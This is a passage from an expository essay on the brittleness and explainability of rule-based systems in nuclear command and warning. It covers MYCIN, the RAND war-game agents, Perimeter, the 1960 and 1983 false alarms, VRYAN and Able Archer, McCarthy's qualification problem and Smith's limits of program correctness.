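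Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain of reasoning. The display then shows that MYCIN needs the family because Rule 003 uses it to identify the particular organism. Typing HOW moves down the chain. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established the bacteria's use of oxygen, it displays Rule 027, which supported that conclusion with a certainty of 0.8 and the alternative, that they live only without oxygen, with 0.2. If the doctor asks how it established the staining result, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

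MYCIN could produce these replies because it kept a record of the consultation, called a history tree. The tree listed every goal the program had pursued, the rules it had tried for each goal, and why any rule had failed. Doctors could therefore also ask about conclusions MYCIN had not reached, for example, why it had ruled out streptococcus. The program could turn any rule into a readable sentence because the programmers had built all the rules from 60 standard elements, each with an English template.

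If–then rules made this kind of explanation easier, but programmers still had to add the record, the templates and a dictionary of about 1,400 words. The doctor also needed time to ask, and could type a command whenever MYCIN paused for information. Scott and colleagues note that if a program runs without consulting its user, the user can ask questions only after it has printed its conclusions. A missile-warning system is closer to that case. SAGE explained much less than MYCIN, but a screen on the console did show operators why the program had rejected an instruction.

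Such commands would have been more useful in the NORAD false alarm of 3 June 1980 than in that of November 1979. In 1980, a HOW command at SAC would have traced the 200 missiles to a message from NORAD. The same command at NORAD would have found no report of any missile, and the mismatch would have pointed to the equipment between the two. In 1979, a trace would have led from the missiles on the screen to reports of missiles, which were what the test data imitated. Unless the record also showed which computer had supplied the reports, the officers would have had an orderly explanation of a false conclusion. Like MYCIN's "You said so", a trace ends at the inputs, and somebody has to check those by other means.

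A trace also leaves out the reasons for the rules. When William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, built a teaching program around its explanations, he found that they helped students surprisingly little. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, he argued that rules like MYCIN's are shortcuts derived from models of disease, and that only those models can justify them. Rule 037, for instance, links infections caught outside hospital with one family of bacteria but does not explain the link. Similarly, an operator who read the brightness threshold in a satellite's detection rule would still not know why the engineers chose it or what else might reach it.

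Darlington (2008) cites a survey in which doctors ranked explanation as the most important requirement for a program that gave medical advice. But he found that few expert systems provided acceptable explanations, and that research on explanation in healthcare systems had largely stopped after MYCIN.

### The RAND Strategy Assessment System

In the 1980s the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, built the RAND Strategy Assessment System, a computerised war game for the Pentagon's Director of Net Assessment. RAND wrote rules for the system's decisions about nuclear war and made transparency a formal requirement. The system was used for analysis and did not control any weapons.

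Computer models could replace any of the teams in the game. A Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union and its allies, and a Blue Agent for the United States and NATO. A Green Agent handled other countries, while a Force Agent calculated the results of combat and kept track of game time. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) explains how analysts wrote the part of each agent that stood in for the national leadership. Since nobody could be sure how real leaders would behave, the analysts wrote alternative versions called "Ivans" and "Sams".

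An analyst first wrote a short essay on the imagined leader's world view, strategy and temperament, then a checklist of attributes, such as willingness to use nuclear weapons, and then a set of guiding principles. Ivan K, one of the Soviet versions, was willing to escalate to pre-empt an attack, and would never stop fighting if Blue was going to carry on vigorously. The analyst then turned the principles into rules. One rule applied when Soviet forces were fighting a conventional war in Southwest Asia and American forces were not yet involved. If the United States was deploying its Rapid Deployment Force, Ivan K would treat this as warning of a war with the United States there.

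Analysts could also write rules as tables, which the computer ran directly. The three rows below come from an illustrative table for Sam 5, an American version, in a conventional war in Europe. "Any" means the rule ignores that column.

| Main theatre | Situation elsewhere | Prospects | Risks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals met | Good | Any | Any | End the war |
| Progress | Good | Good | Low | Continue the conventional war |
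| No progress | Bad | Bad | Any | Use nuclear weapons in Europe as a demonstration |

A reader can see from the last row that Sam 5 would use nuclear weapons however high the risks were, and can object. Davis and colleagues wanted to make this possible. They wrote that neither they nor their sponsors had any interest in a "black box" that would make "mysterious and arbitrary decisions" about escalation or ending a war.

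RAND developed a programming language, Rand-Abel, so that specialists in strategy with little knowledge of computers could read and change the important rules. The designers wanted to avoid using programmers as go-betweens, because the finished code might differ from what the specialist had meant in ways that were hard to detect. The system automatically produced a log of the reasons for its decisions, and analysts could return to an earlier point in a game and try another course. *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (Schwabe, 1985) describes the same approach for the commanders below the national leadership. Most of the rules for these commanders were statements that people could read and the computer could run.

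Only people who knew the abbreviations could read the rules. Davis and colleagues warned that the combined effect of many rules could be as hard to understand as ordinary computer code.

A more basic limit was that nobody could check whether the rules were true. MYCIN's developers could ask doctors who had treated thousands of infections, but no one had experience of a war between the superpowers. Davis and colleagues accepted that they could not validate the models' predictions even in principle, which made it more important for analysts to see the logic. They pointed out, for example, that Ivan K arguably ought to stop fighting once the chance of success was almost zero. They had assumed that Ivan K would back down only if forced to, because nations have found it so hard to end wars on the basis of such calculations. An analyst who disagreed could find that assumption and change it. *Some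 Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (Davis, 1989) describes using different Red Agents to represent alternative mindsets and military strategies.

Within the game, the programming language prevented the Red Agent from accessing the Blue Agent's reasoning. To predict what Blue would do, Red could run a simulated game inside the main one, using its own model of Blue, which might be wrong. An analyst at RAND could open both sets of rules and compare them, but no leader in Washington or Moscow could do that with the real rules.

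### What leaders knew

Much less is recorded about how well national leaders understood the rules in their own systems. Jimmy Carter did ask questions, in 1978 after a visit to the Pentagon's command centre and again after the alarms of June 1980. He relied on his advisers for answers, and they relied on the military's records. But NORAD had kept no records of its computers' false reports before the 1980 alarms, so nobody could have given him a complete account.

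American presidents knew that commanders had advance authority to retaliate, because they had granted it themselves. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) traces the practice from Eisenhower to Reagan. Blair wrote in 1993 that the public widely believed the American and Russian armed forces could not physically mount a nuclear attack without codes from their presidents, when in fact the military held all the codes. He leaves open whether any president shared this mistaken belief.

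Senior Soviet officials knew enough about the proposal for fully automatic retaliation to reject it. Computers would have stored data on the attack and then ordered retaliation "without human control", according to *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, a book review in The Independent.

The people who examine a command system's design may not be the ones who later have to rely on the system. The Soviet Union had four general secretaries between November 1982 and March 1985, and each new one would have had to learn from the military what the system did.

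An earlier leader's experience suggests that the controls themselves might reveal little about what they would do. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1972 command exercise in which Kremlin leaders heard that a US attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industrial capacity. When officers then asked Leonid Brezhnev to push a button, according to a general who was there, he trembled and asked the defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" Brezhnev may simply have been frightened, but he had to ask someone what the button would do and trust the answer.

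Officials could also withhold unwelcome results. According to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, they never released a summary of the 1972 findings because they thought it would damage morale too much. Later models were designed to understate the destruction so that nuclear war would look less suicidal. Anyone who saw the results without the assumptions behind them would have drawn a false conclusion, even though the models worked as intended.

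The Soviet computer program VRYAN assessed the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz, citing a 1990 report by a US presidential advisory board, write that the Soviets gave it only selected data, which tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. A leader could have read the whole program and missed the bias, because the bias was in the choice of data.

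### Why Perimeter stayed secret

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter, its system for retaliating after a decapitating strike, secret from its adversary throughout the Cold War. Specialists on the Russian military began publishing articles about it only in the early 1990s. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News that senior American and Russian officials were still reluctant to discuss it, and that Yarynich, his main source, worried he had put himself at risk by speaking openly.

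The secrecy is puzzling because retaliation deters only an attacker who expects it. Suppose an attacker expects to gain B from a surprise attack and lose L if the victim retaliates, and puts the chance of retaliation at q. The attack looks worthwhile only if B exceeds q × L. With a gain of 30 and a loss of 100, the attacker should hold back if q is above 30 per cent.

A secret system can make retaliation more likely without deterring an attack, because attackers act on their own estimate of the chance of retaliation. If Perimeter raised the real chance from 20 to 90 per cent, to use invented figures, an attacker who had never heard of it would still assume 20 per cent, attack, and very probably suffer the retaliation. American planners did have other reasons to expect retaliation, such as Soviet missile submarines.

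Hoffman thought the Soviet Union had made a dangerous mistake by keeping Perimeter secret, because the system could deter an attack only if the United States knew about it (remarks reproduced in Daily Kos, 2009). He believed the secrecy made a world of nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert much more dangerous.

*The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes a passage in which Thompson offered three explanations for the secrecy. Soviet officials were generally extremely secretive. They also feared that the United States would find a way to disable the system if it knew about it. Thompson found the third explanation most interesting, that they had built Perimeter partly to deter themselves, by giving their own leaders a reason not to launch on a doubtful warning.

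The risk of sabotage was a good reason to hide Perimeter's details, but a weaker reason to hide its existence. Avin and Amadae describe how an attacker with a system's source code can search it for weaknesses, and how an attacker without the code can try large numbers of inputs until something fails. Perimeter depended on a few sensors, a bunker and some radio links, so details of any of them would have been valuable to the United States. But the Soviet government could have announced that retaliation would follow the loss of its leaders without revealing where the bunker was or how strong a shock its sensors had to register.

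The idea that the Soviets were deterring themselves also explains only part of the secrecy. If Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, it could do so without the Americans knowing about it, but telling the Americans would not have made it less reassuring unless they had then found a way to disable it. Soviet leaders could have disclosed the system to deter the Americans and still been reassured by it, so habit and the fear of sabotage must account for most of their silence.

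### Experiments on openly automated threats

According to an old argument, a government could make its threats more believable by telling its adversary about an automatic system. Two nuclear powers in a crisis resemble two drivers heading towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, and the economist Thomas Schelling used this image for threats that leave the person making them no way out. Handing a launch decision to a computer might have the same effect, since the prospect of terrible consequences does not deter a computer.

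Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom, which they reported in a 2025 paper and then in a journal version, *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps the decision to launch, while in the other he announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed his orders.

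In the two public surveys, each respondent read one version, chosen at random. Because only 117 members of Parliament (MPs) took part in the third survey, each read both versions, in random order. The second survey omitted a sentence from the first that said a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the other threat.

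| Survey | Respondents | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to back down | Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed the NATO action, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
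| October 2024 | 117 MPs | No significant difference; about 39% for both | Higher: support for the NATO action fell by about 9 points | No significant difference |

Automation's clearest effect was on the public's belief in the threat. The gap in the first survey was 12.3 points, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if automation made no difference. But no single effect appeared in all three surveys. The MPs were more willing to back down even though they thought the automated threat no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, or may have thought an unprecedented automatic threat would be easier to cite as an excuse for backing down.

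They had also predicted that an automated threat would make the public see Russia as more threatening, want more military spending and become less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. None of these effects was significant when they compared the automated threat with the one that left Putin in control, but all three appeared when they compared it with a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons explicitly. The public backlash against an automated threat might therefore come more from how explicit it is than from the automation itself.

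The surveys measured what people said about an imaginary crisis, and a leader facing a real one would have more information and much more to lose. The respondents were all British, the threat came from Russia, and Estonia is an ally the UK has promised to defend. The results might differ for another country or with less at stake.

The scenario also differed from the one Perimeter was built for, which was retaliation after a nuclear attack. In the scenario, Putin threatened to use nuclear weapons first, in support of an invasion, and many people would doubt such a threat if he could still change his mind. A threat to retaliate is easier to believe, so automating it might add less credibility. Schwartz and Horowitz leave that question to later research, and stress that their results do not justify any country automating its launches.

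Perhaps the most important difference from real life is that respondents knew the automatic system existed and was switched on, which a real adversary would have to find out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more believable with a public statement, a private message or a demonstration. A demonstration works only if the other side understands what it is watching. US intelligence watched the Perimeter exercise of November 1984 and saw what looked like an ordinary test.

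## Situations the rule writers did not foresee

A rule-based warning system can misread an event much as US intelligence misread the Perimeter exercise. Its sensors and computers work and the program follows its rules exactly, but the output is wrong because the rule writers did not foresee the situation.

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when a situation differs from those the designers had in mind. People also do worse in unfamiliar situations, but they often notice that something is odd and become less sure of themselves. A rule-based program can go straight from right answers to wrong ones with no drop in its reported confidence. Brittleness also differs from a breakdown, such as that of the NORAD chip that wrote twos in June 1980, because a brittle system fails while following its rules.

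A rule can fail in an unforeseen situation for at least three reasons. Something harmless may produce the signal that designers associated with a missile. The rule may depend on a false belief about what the adversary will do. Or all of the rule's conditions may actually be met, but because of events unrelated to an attack.

### Moonrise at Thule

On 5 October 1960, only a few days after entering service, the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland detected the moon rising over Norway and reported it as a large missile attack on North America. NORAD's equipment rated the warning as 99.9 per cent certain.

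The rule was, roughly, to report an attack if the radar received echoes from objects that were rising over the horizon and seemed to be within missile range. The moon could satisfy this rule because a radar measures distance by timing how long each echo takes to return, and in a simple design the computer counts from the most recent pulse. If a radar sends thirty pulses a second, this method works for anything closer than 5,000 kilometres, because radio waves can travel that far and back in a thirtieth of a second. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so its echo takes 2.56 seconds to return. By then the radar has sent another 76 pulses, and the computer, counting from the last of them, would place the moon only 4,000 kilometres away.

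Officers at NORAD could not check the report of a missile attack against a satellite, because the United States had no warning satellites yet. Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader was. Nikita Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, so a Soviet attack seemed unlikely. No missiles arrived, and engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from the moon.

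The designers had the relevant knowledge. US Army engineers had bounced radar signals off the moon in 1946, and astronomers can calculate the time of moonrise years in advance. But apparently nobody had considered how the moon would affect a rule about missiles. A new system is especially likely to contain such gaps, because it has operated in so few situations. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) cautioned that a new Chinese warning system would add to the risk of a mistaken launch, since false alarms have been more common early in a system's life.

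### Sunlight and the Oko satellites

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Oko satellite system, which had been in full service for about a year, reported missiles rising from the United States. Its rule was to report a launch if a satellite detected an infrared source near the Earth's edge that was as bright as a missile's exhaust and moved like a missile. Engineers had the satellites view the Earth's edge at a slant partly to prevent false alarms. Geoffrey Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that light from clouds or snow there must pass through a lot of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbs much of it.

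The satellite's slanting view probably caused the alarm that night. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the positions of the satellite, the missile base and the sun. The satellite, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up, and a straight line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have led to the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox the angle was so low that high clouds could have reflected concentrated light towards the satellite, like mirrors. The thinner air at that height would also have absorbed less of the light. The computer counted five launches as different clouds began to reflect the light.

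Forden and colleagues call the cloud explanation a guess. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, likewise attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflected sunlight, but he co-wrote the earlier article, so his account isn't independent. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer that night, provides better support. He gave the Danish journalist Anna Libak much the same explanation and told her that Soviet scientists had spent several years on the problem. Libak (2004), in *Nuclear War*, quotes him as saying that American territory could, in rare conditions, act as a mirror.

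The designers seem to have known that sunlight could cause problems, but to have worried mainly that it would blind a satellite and make it miss a launch. According to Podvig, they planned for several satellites to cover the missile fields at once, so that direct sunlight or reflections off clouds would be less likely to blind them all. On 26 September, however, sunlight appears to have produced what looked like a launch.

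Engineers later modified the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. In 1984 the Soviet Union also put a warning satellite above the equatorial Atlantic. A mirror-like reflection goes mainly in one direction, so a cloud that dazzled one satellite would be unlikely to dazzle another in a very different position.

Forden and colleagues connect this satellite with the false alarm. The link is plausible, but they may overstate it, because Podvig records that the Soviet Union registered the orbital position in 1981 and originally expected to begin using it in 1982, before the alarm. The alarm may still have hurried the launch, or led officials to use an older type of satellite while they waited for a better one.

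### Petrov's reasons and doubts

Petrov normally worked in the analysis department at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control centre south of Moscow, but was standing in for a friend as an operations officer. He had also written instructions for the technical staff, so he understood the system unusually well. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls a siren, a red screen with the word "launch" on it, and a reliability rating of "highest". Over the next few minutes the system registered four more launches, and the alert changed to "missile strike".

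His reasons for doubting it come from interviews he gave many years later, and they vary a little:

- There were too few missiles. He had learned to expect a massive attack, and thought the United States would not begin a war with five.
- He could not see a missile's trail on the monitors. He had watched many American test launches, and each had appeared as a bright funnel that grew longer.
- Just before midnight he had noticed the line between day and night crossing the United States as the satellite came into position. He thought the abrupt change might upset its calculations.
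- The alert was too clean. It had passed 28 or 29 separate checks, and he was not sure that a real target could do so in those conditions.

In February 1999 David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* quoted him as also describing his decision as "a funny feeling in my gut".

The missing trail was probably Petrov's best technical evidence, although the rules gave it little weight. Soviet designers had dropped the plan for an operator to judge the satellite picture alongside the computer. Operators still had an auxiliary picture, a wide view that Podvig says came from smaller telescopes on each satellite. But Petrov told the BBC that the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer's readings. He also mentioned operators who had registered no missiles. If they were watching ground radars, their reports could not yet have been much help, because a missile from Montana would not have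 come within radar range so soon.

Petrov telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm. He told Libak that the command post above him had already received the warning automatically, although popular accounts often say he kept it to himself. He put the odds that the warning was real at even, and was not certain it was false until about 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. An official inquiry reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook.

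The reading of "highest" reliability, like the 99.9 per cent at Thule, was less informative than it seemed. Let a be the chance of a real attack on a given night, n the chance that random noise passes every check, and u the chance that some cause the designers never considered does so. If an attack would certainly set off the alarm, then

P(attack | alarm) ≈ a / (a + n + u)

Suppose a is 1 in 100,000 and n is 1 in 100 million. Designers who leave out u will calculate that an alarm is 99.9 per cent likely to mean an attack. If sunlight on clouds can set off the alarm on one night in 1,000, the true probability is about 1 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate why passing 29 checks was such weak evidence of an attack. Extra checks make n smaller, but they do not reduce u if a reflection can pass them all, and checks on the same satellite's data may share the same weakness.

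Petrov's argument about the number of missiles was sensible, but it also relied on luck, because the number of apparent launches depended on the clouds. Forden thinks that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of them, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake. That seems less likely if, as Podvig maintains, Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating. But with hundreds of apparent launches, Petrov would have had one less reason to dismiss the alarm.

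His argument also assumed that an American attack would be massive. In January 1995 Russian radar technicians took a single Norwegian research rocket seriously because, according to Forden, its flight resembled that of an American missile sent to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. An officer expecting that kind of attack would have found five missiles much more worrying.

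### RYaN's theory of the enemy

The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, built a belief about American behaviour into VRYAN, its computer model of the risk of a first strike. It called the wider project RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"; the V adds the word for "surprise". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, partly declassified in 2015, gives the fullest description of the model among the sources discussed here.

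The KGB developed the model in the 1970s and began using it in 1979. It contained 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The model used this data to calculate Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Its designers thought 60 per cent would be enough to keep the Soviet Union safe from a first strike, and 70 per cent would give a desirable margin. If the figure fell below the critical threshold of 40 per cent, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

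By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45. According to a partly censored passage in the review, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks if it fell below 40. But the Board found no apparent link between the model and any military plan, and no evidence that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had prepared for that case. Politburo members received the results about once a month, but it is unclear how much they relied on them.

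A single score made from thousands of elements depends heavily on how they are weighted. Suppose a much simpler model compares only heavy industry, where the Soviet Union is at 90 per cent of the American level, and computing, where it is at 20 per cent. If heavy industry counts three times as much as computing, the score is 72.5, above the desirable margin. Reversing the weights lowers it to 37.5, below the critical threshold. Weights that suited a war of steel and tanks might therefore produce a misleading score in the 1980s.

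The main error was inferring American intentions from the model's measure of strength, and better weights would not have corrected it. The inference depended on a rule that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it became decisively stronger. The measurement itself may have been fairly good. US intelligence ran similar simulations and concluded that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its military aims. But Soviet weakness did not mean that an attack was coming. The United States had been the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union.

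In a study of the war scare, the CIA (1997) traces Soviet officials' belief partly to memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941. Soviet military writers also held that the side that struck first with massed nuclear weapons would have an overwhelming advantage, and planners who believed this could easily assume that the Americans did too. Some of the officials' technical information was also wrong. The Board notes that Warsaw Pact sources gave the Pershing II missile a range of 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach the Moscow area from West Germany. Its actual range, 1,800 kilometres, was too short for that.

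### How collectors fed the model

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. The KGB then ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming attack. Its lists of things to watch included the president's airborne headquarters, cruise missiles at Greenham Common in England, blood-donor drives, slaughterhouses, post offices, and movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. Some officers thought the lists were poor because the deadlines for drawing them up were so short.

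Each sign had some logic, since a government expecting casualties might collect blood and rich people expecting a war might move their valuables. But a blood drive is useful evidence of an attack only if it is much more common before attacks than at other times, and hospitals need blood in peacetime too. From February 1983 the KGB required its offices in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. These reports could have shown Moscow how often nothing was happening, but the London office often failed to send them.

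The Board describes how the collection became self-reinforcing, as Moscow's anxiety produced more reports, which made it more anxious. Most officers in London doubted that an attack was near, but they sent whatever fitted the list, often without explaining the context or naming a source. In March 1984 the head of the office told an officer to report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common. The story came from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Officers also reported a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

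The officers followed their instructions, and many of the events they reported were real. The project had no good way to recognise a country that was stronger than the Soviet Union, made hostile speeches and held many military exercises, but was not going to attack.

### The dispute over Able Archer 83

NATO held such an exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983. Able Archer was an annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, but that year it used a new way of sending release orders and, on paper, moved NATO forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The Soviets usually assumed in their own exercises that NATO would begin a surprise attack under cover of a training manoeuvre, so a realistic rehearsal could look like the attack preparations the KGB was searching for.

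On 8 or 9 November Moscow told KGB offices in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases. According to the Board, the Soviet military had already begun its own preparations. It made more than 36 intelligence flights and suspended most other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. It also moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them. The alert seems to have ended on 11 November, when the exercise did.

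American intelligence agencies at first thought that none of this showed real fear. In estimates in May and August 1984, they wrote that Soviet leaders did not believe a conflict was imminent and that Soviet warnings of war were propaganda. They had found no sign of the large-scale mobilisation they would have expected before a Soviet attack on NATO. The historian Simon Miles supports this sceptical view in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Drawing on archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, he argues that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers followed the exercise calmly.

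The Board had little doubt that the Soviet Union was genuinely worried, but admitted that it was hard to judge how worried. It pointed out that Soviet commanders ordered many of their preparations in secret, which would make little sense if they were propaganda. It thought at least some Soviet forces were preparing either to strike first or to respond to a NATO attack. Bad luck or faulty intelligence might have persuaded those forces that an attack had begun. The Board called this account a plausible interpretation.

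The disagreement about RYaN may be partly about what the name covers. The computer model was running by 1979, according to the Board, while the KGB was still sending out new collection requirements in 1983. The evidence for unusual Soviet military precautions is stronger than the evidence that anyone in Moscow came close to ordering a strike. The Board's report does not identify such a decision, although censors removed many passages on the Soviet response. The precautions could still have been dangerous, since NATO might have responded with its own alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise did not raise their forces' alert level, and the Board thought they were right, though the officers acted on instinct and without guidance.

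### An accident while Perimeter is active

Perimeter could in principle have failed even if all its sensors were accurate and nobody had misjudged the enemy. Suppose that during a crisis in the late 1980s Soviet leaders activate the system as a precaution. Crews are moving nuclear warheads out of storage, as they did during Able Archer, and one warhead explodes by accident. Perimeter's sensors register the flash, the shock and the radiation. The explosion also destroys a communications centre that carries the link to the General Staff.

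All three conditions that the machine checks are met, so the duty officers in the bunker now have the authority to launch. But no enemy has attacked, and the leaders are alive in Moscow, trying to find out what happened.

Perimeter's designers needed a way to tell whether an enemy had attacked and whether anybody was left to decide on a response. No instrument can measure either directly, so the designers used explosions and lost contact as substitutes. These work as long as nothing else produces both. The table compares four situations, assuming that the leaders have already activated Perimeter.

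| What has happened | Explosions reported? | Contact lost? | Effect of the rule | Does it suit the designers' purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack kills the leaders | Yes | Yes | Authority passes to the bunker | Yes |
| A Soviet warhead explodes by accident and cuts the link | Yes | Yes | Authority passes to the bunker | No |
| A nuclear attack hits missile bases, but the leaders can still be reached | Yes | No | Perimeter waits | Yes |
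| An attack with conventional weapons kills the leaders | No | Yes | Perimeter waits | Perhaps not |

The attack that kills the leaders and the accident that cuts the link give the machine exactly the same inputs, so a fixed rule must produce the same result in both cases, and that result will be wrong in one of them. The conventional attack also kills the leaders, but the rule does not pass on their authority because there has been no nuclear explosion.

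As with NORAD's two-sensor rule, requiring both explosions and lost contact gives strong protection only if the two are unrelated. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion during a crisis, and the link is down for one minute in every thousand. If neither affected the other, an explosion would coincide with a broken link in about one crisis in 10 million. But if one explosion in five destroyed the link, the two would coincide in about one crisis in 50,000, or 200 times as often. Accidents are also more likely in a crisis, because crews handle more weapons and work faster. That is also when leaders would activate the system.

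The real Perimeter may have been less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Its designers probably included radiation sensors so that an exploding fuel tank or ammunition store would not count as a nuclear attack. A reactor accident might release radiation, as Chernobyl did in 1986, but without the flash and shock of a nuclear weapon. The system may also have needed reports from several places, which would rule out most single accidents. Podvig gives a stricter condition, the loss of both the leadership and the central command post, which one broken cable would not have met. The series of queries that Topychkanov describes would also still work if one link failed, but not if a failure silenced every command centre.

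No nuclear weapon is known to have exploded by accident during the Cold War, and according to most accounts the officers in the Perimeter bunker still had to act before anything was launched. If they knew there had been only one explosion, they might have judged it too small to be a real attack, as Petrov did with the five missiles. But Perimeter was built partly to respond to a single warhead on Moscow, so they would also have needed to know where the explosion was.

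## Whether more rules can close the gaps

Engineers usually respond to a gap in their rules by writing another rule. After moon echoes caused a false alarm in 1960 and reflected sunlight caused another in 1983, they added filters for both. But a new rule can create a new gap. If Perimeter required explosions in several places, to avoid mistaking a single accident for an attack, it would no longer respond to a single warhead on Moscow. With an exception for Moscow, an accident near the city could again be mistaken for an attack.

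### Why the list of exceptions has no end

The argument that more rules cannot close the gaps is that a rule applies only under the conditions its writer listed, and nobody has a complete list of what could make a rule give the wrong result, except in settings like board games. People can write only a finite number of rules, so every set leaves some cases out.

Taken literally, the conclusion is false, because one short rule can cover infinitely many cases. The refrigerator alarm has a response to every possible temperature, since it either calls the pharmacist or does nothing. The difficulty is that a rule's response may be wrong in some cases, as when the alarm stays silent while the vaccines freeze.

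More rules would not help where an accident and an attack give the system identical readings, as they could with Perimeter. Designers would then need to add another sensor, or a person who can find out more.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, called the difficulty of listing every condition a rule depends on the qualification problem. One of his examples was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs unbroken oars that fit the rowlocks, and it must not leak. A reader can always think of another condition, and each one added makes the rule harder to use because someone has to check it before setting off.

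People get by in such cases by assuming that nothing is wrong unless they have a reason to think otherwise. McCarthy developed a form of logic that works similarly. Let S mean that a radar signal looks like a missile, M that there is a missile, and Ab that something abnormal is happening. The rule is

S ∧ ¬Ab → M

where ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". The program treats Ab as false unless the facts it has been given imply that it is true. Engineers can then add exceptions one at a time, such as "if the moon is in the beam, then Ab", without rewriting the main rule. But someone still has to think of the moon. Until then, the program will treat a moonrise as a normal night.

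In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), McCarthy gave an example from MYCIN, the medical program that could explain its reasoning to doctors. When doctors used it as intended, MYCIN scored as well as experts in bacterial diseases and better than practising physicians. But if a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before the two weeks ended. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, so doctors have to treat the diarrhoea at once.

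MYCIN's programmers could have corrected its advice on cholera by adding a rule about replacing fluids, but the cause of the mistake would have remained. The program's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but contained nothing about illness or death. MYCIN therefore could not work out that a treatment might work against the bacteria but too slowly to save the patient.

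MYCIN dealt better with bacteria it had no record of. One was *Legionella*, which causes Legionnaires' disease and was understood only after the program was finished. A doctor who typed in an unknown name got the reply "unrecognized response" and knew to look elsewhere. In the cholera case the rules applied, so the doctor got no such notice. The false alarms caused by the moon and the sun were like the cholera case, because the signals met a rule's conditions.

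### What a proof of correctness proves

Program verification might cover cases that testing cannot. Computer scientists use it to prove mathematically that a program will always do what its specification requires. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox and Stanford, examined what such a proof is worth in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. His first example is a program that must take a number C and find A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets this specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, which also meet the specification.

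The proof is sound, since 1 × 14 = 14, but the specification left out something the programmer wanted. Adding a rule that neither A nor B may be 1 still allows −1 and −14. Smith therefore thought "correctness" was a misleading word for what such proofs show. They show that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are consistent with each other.

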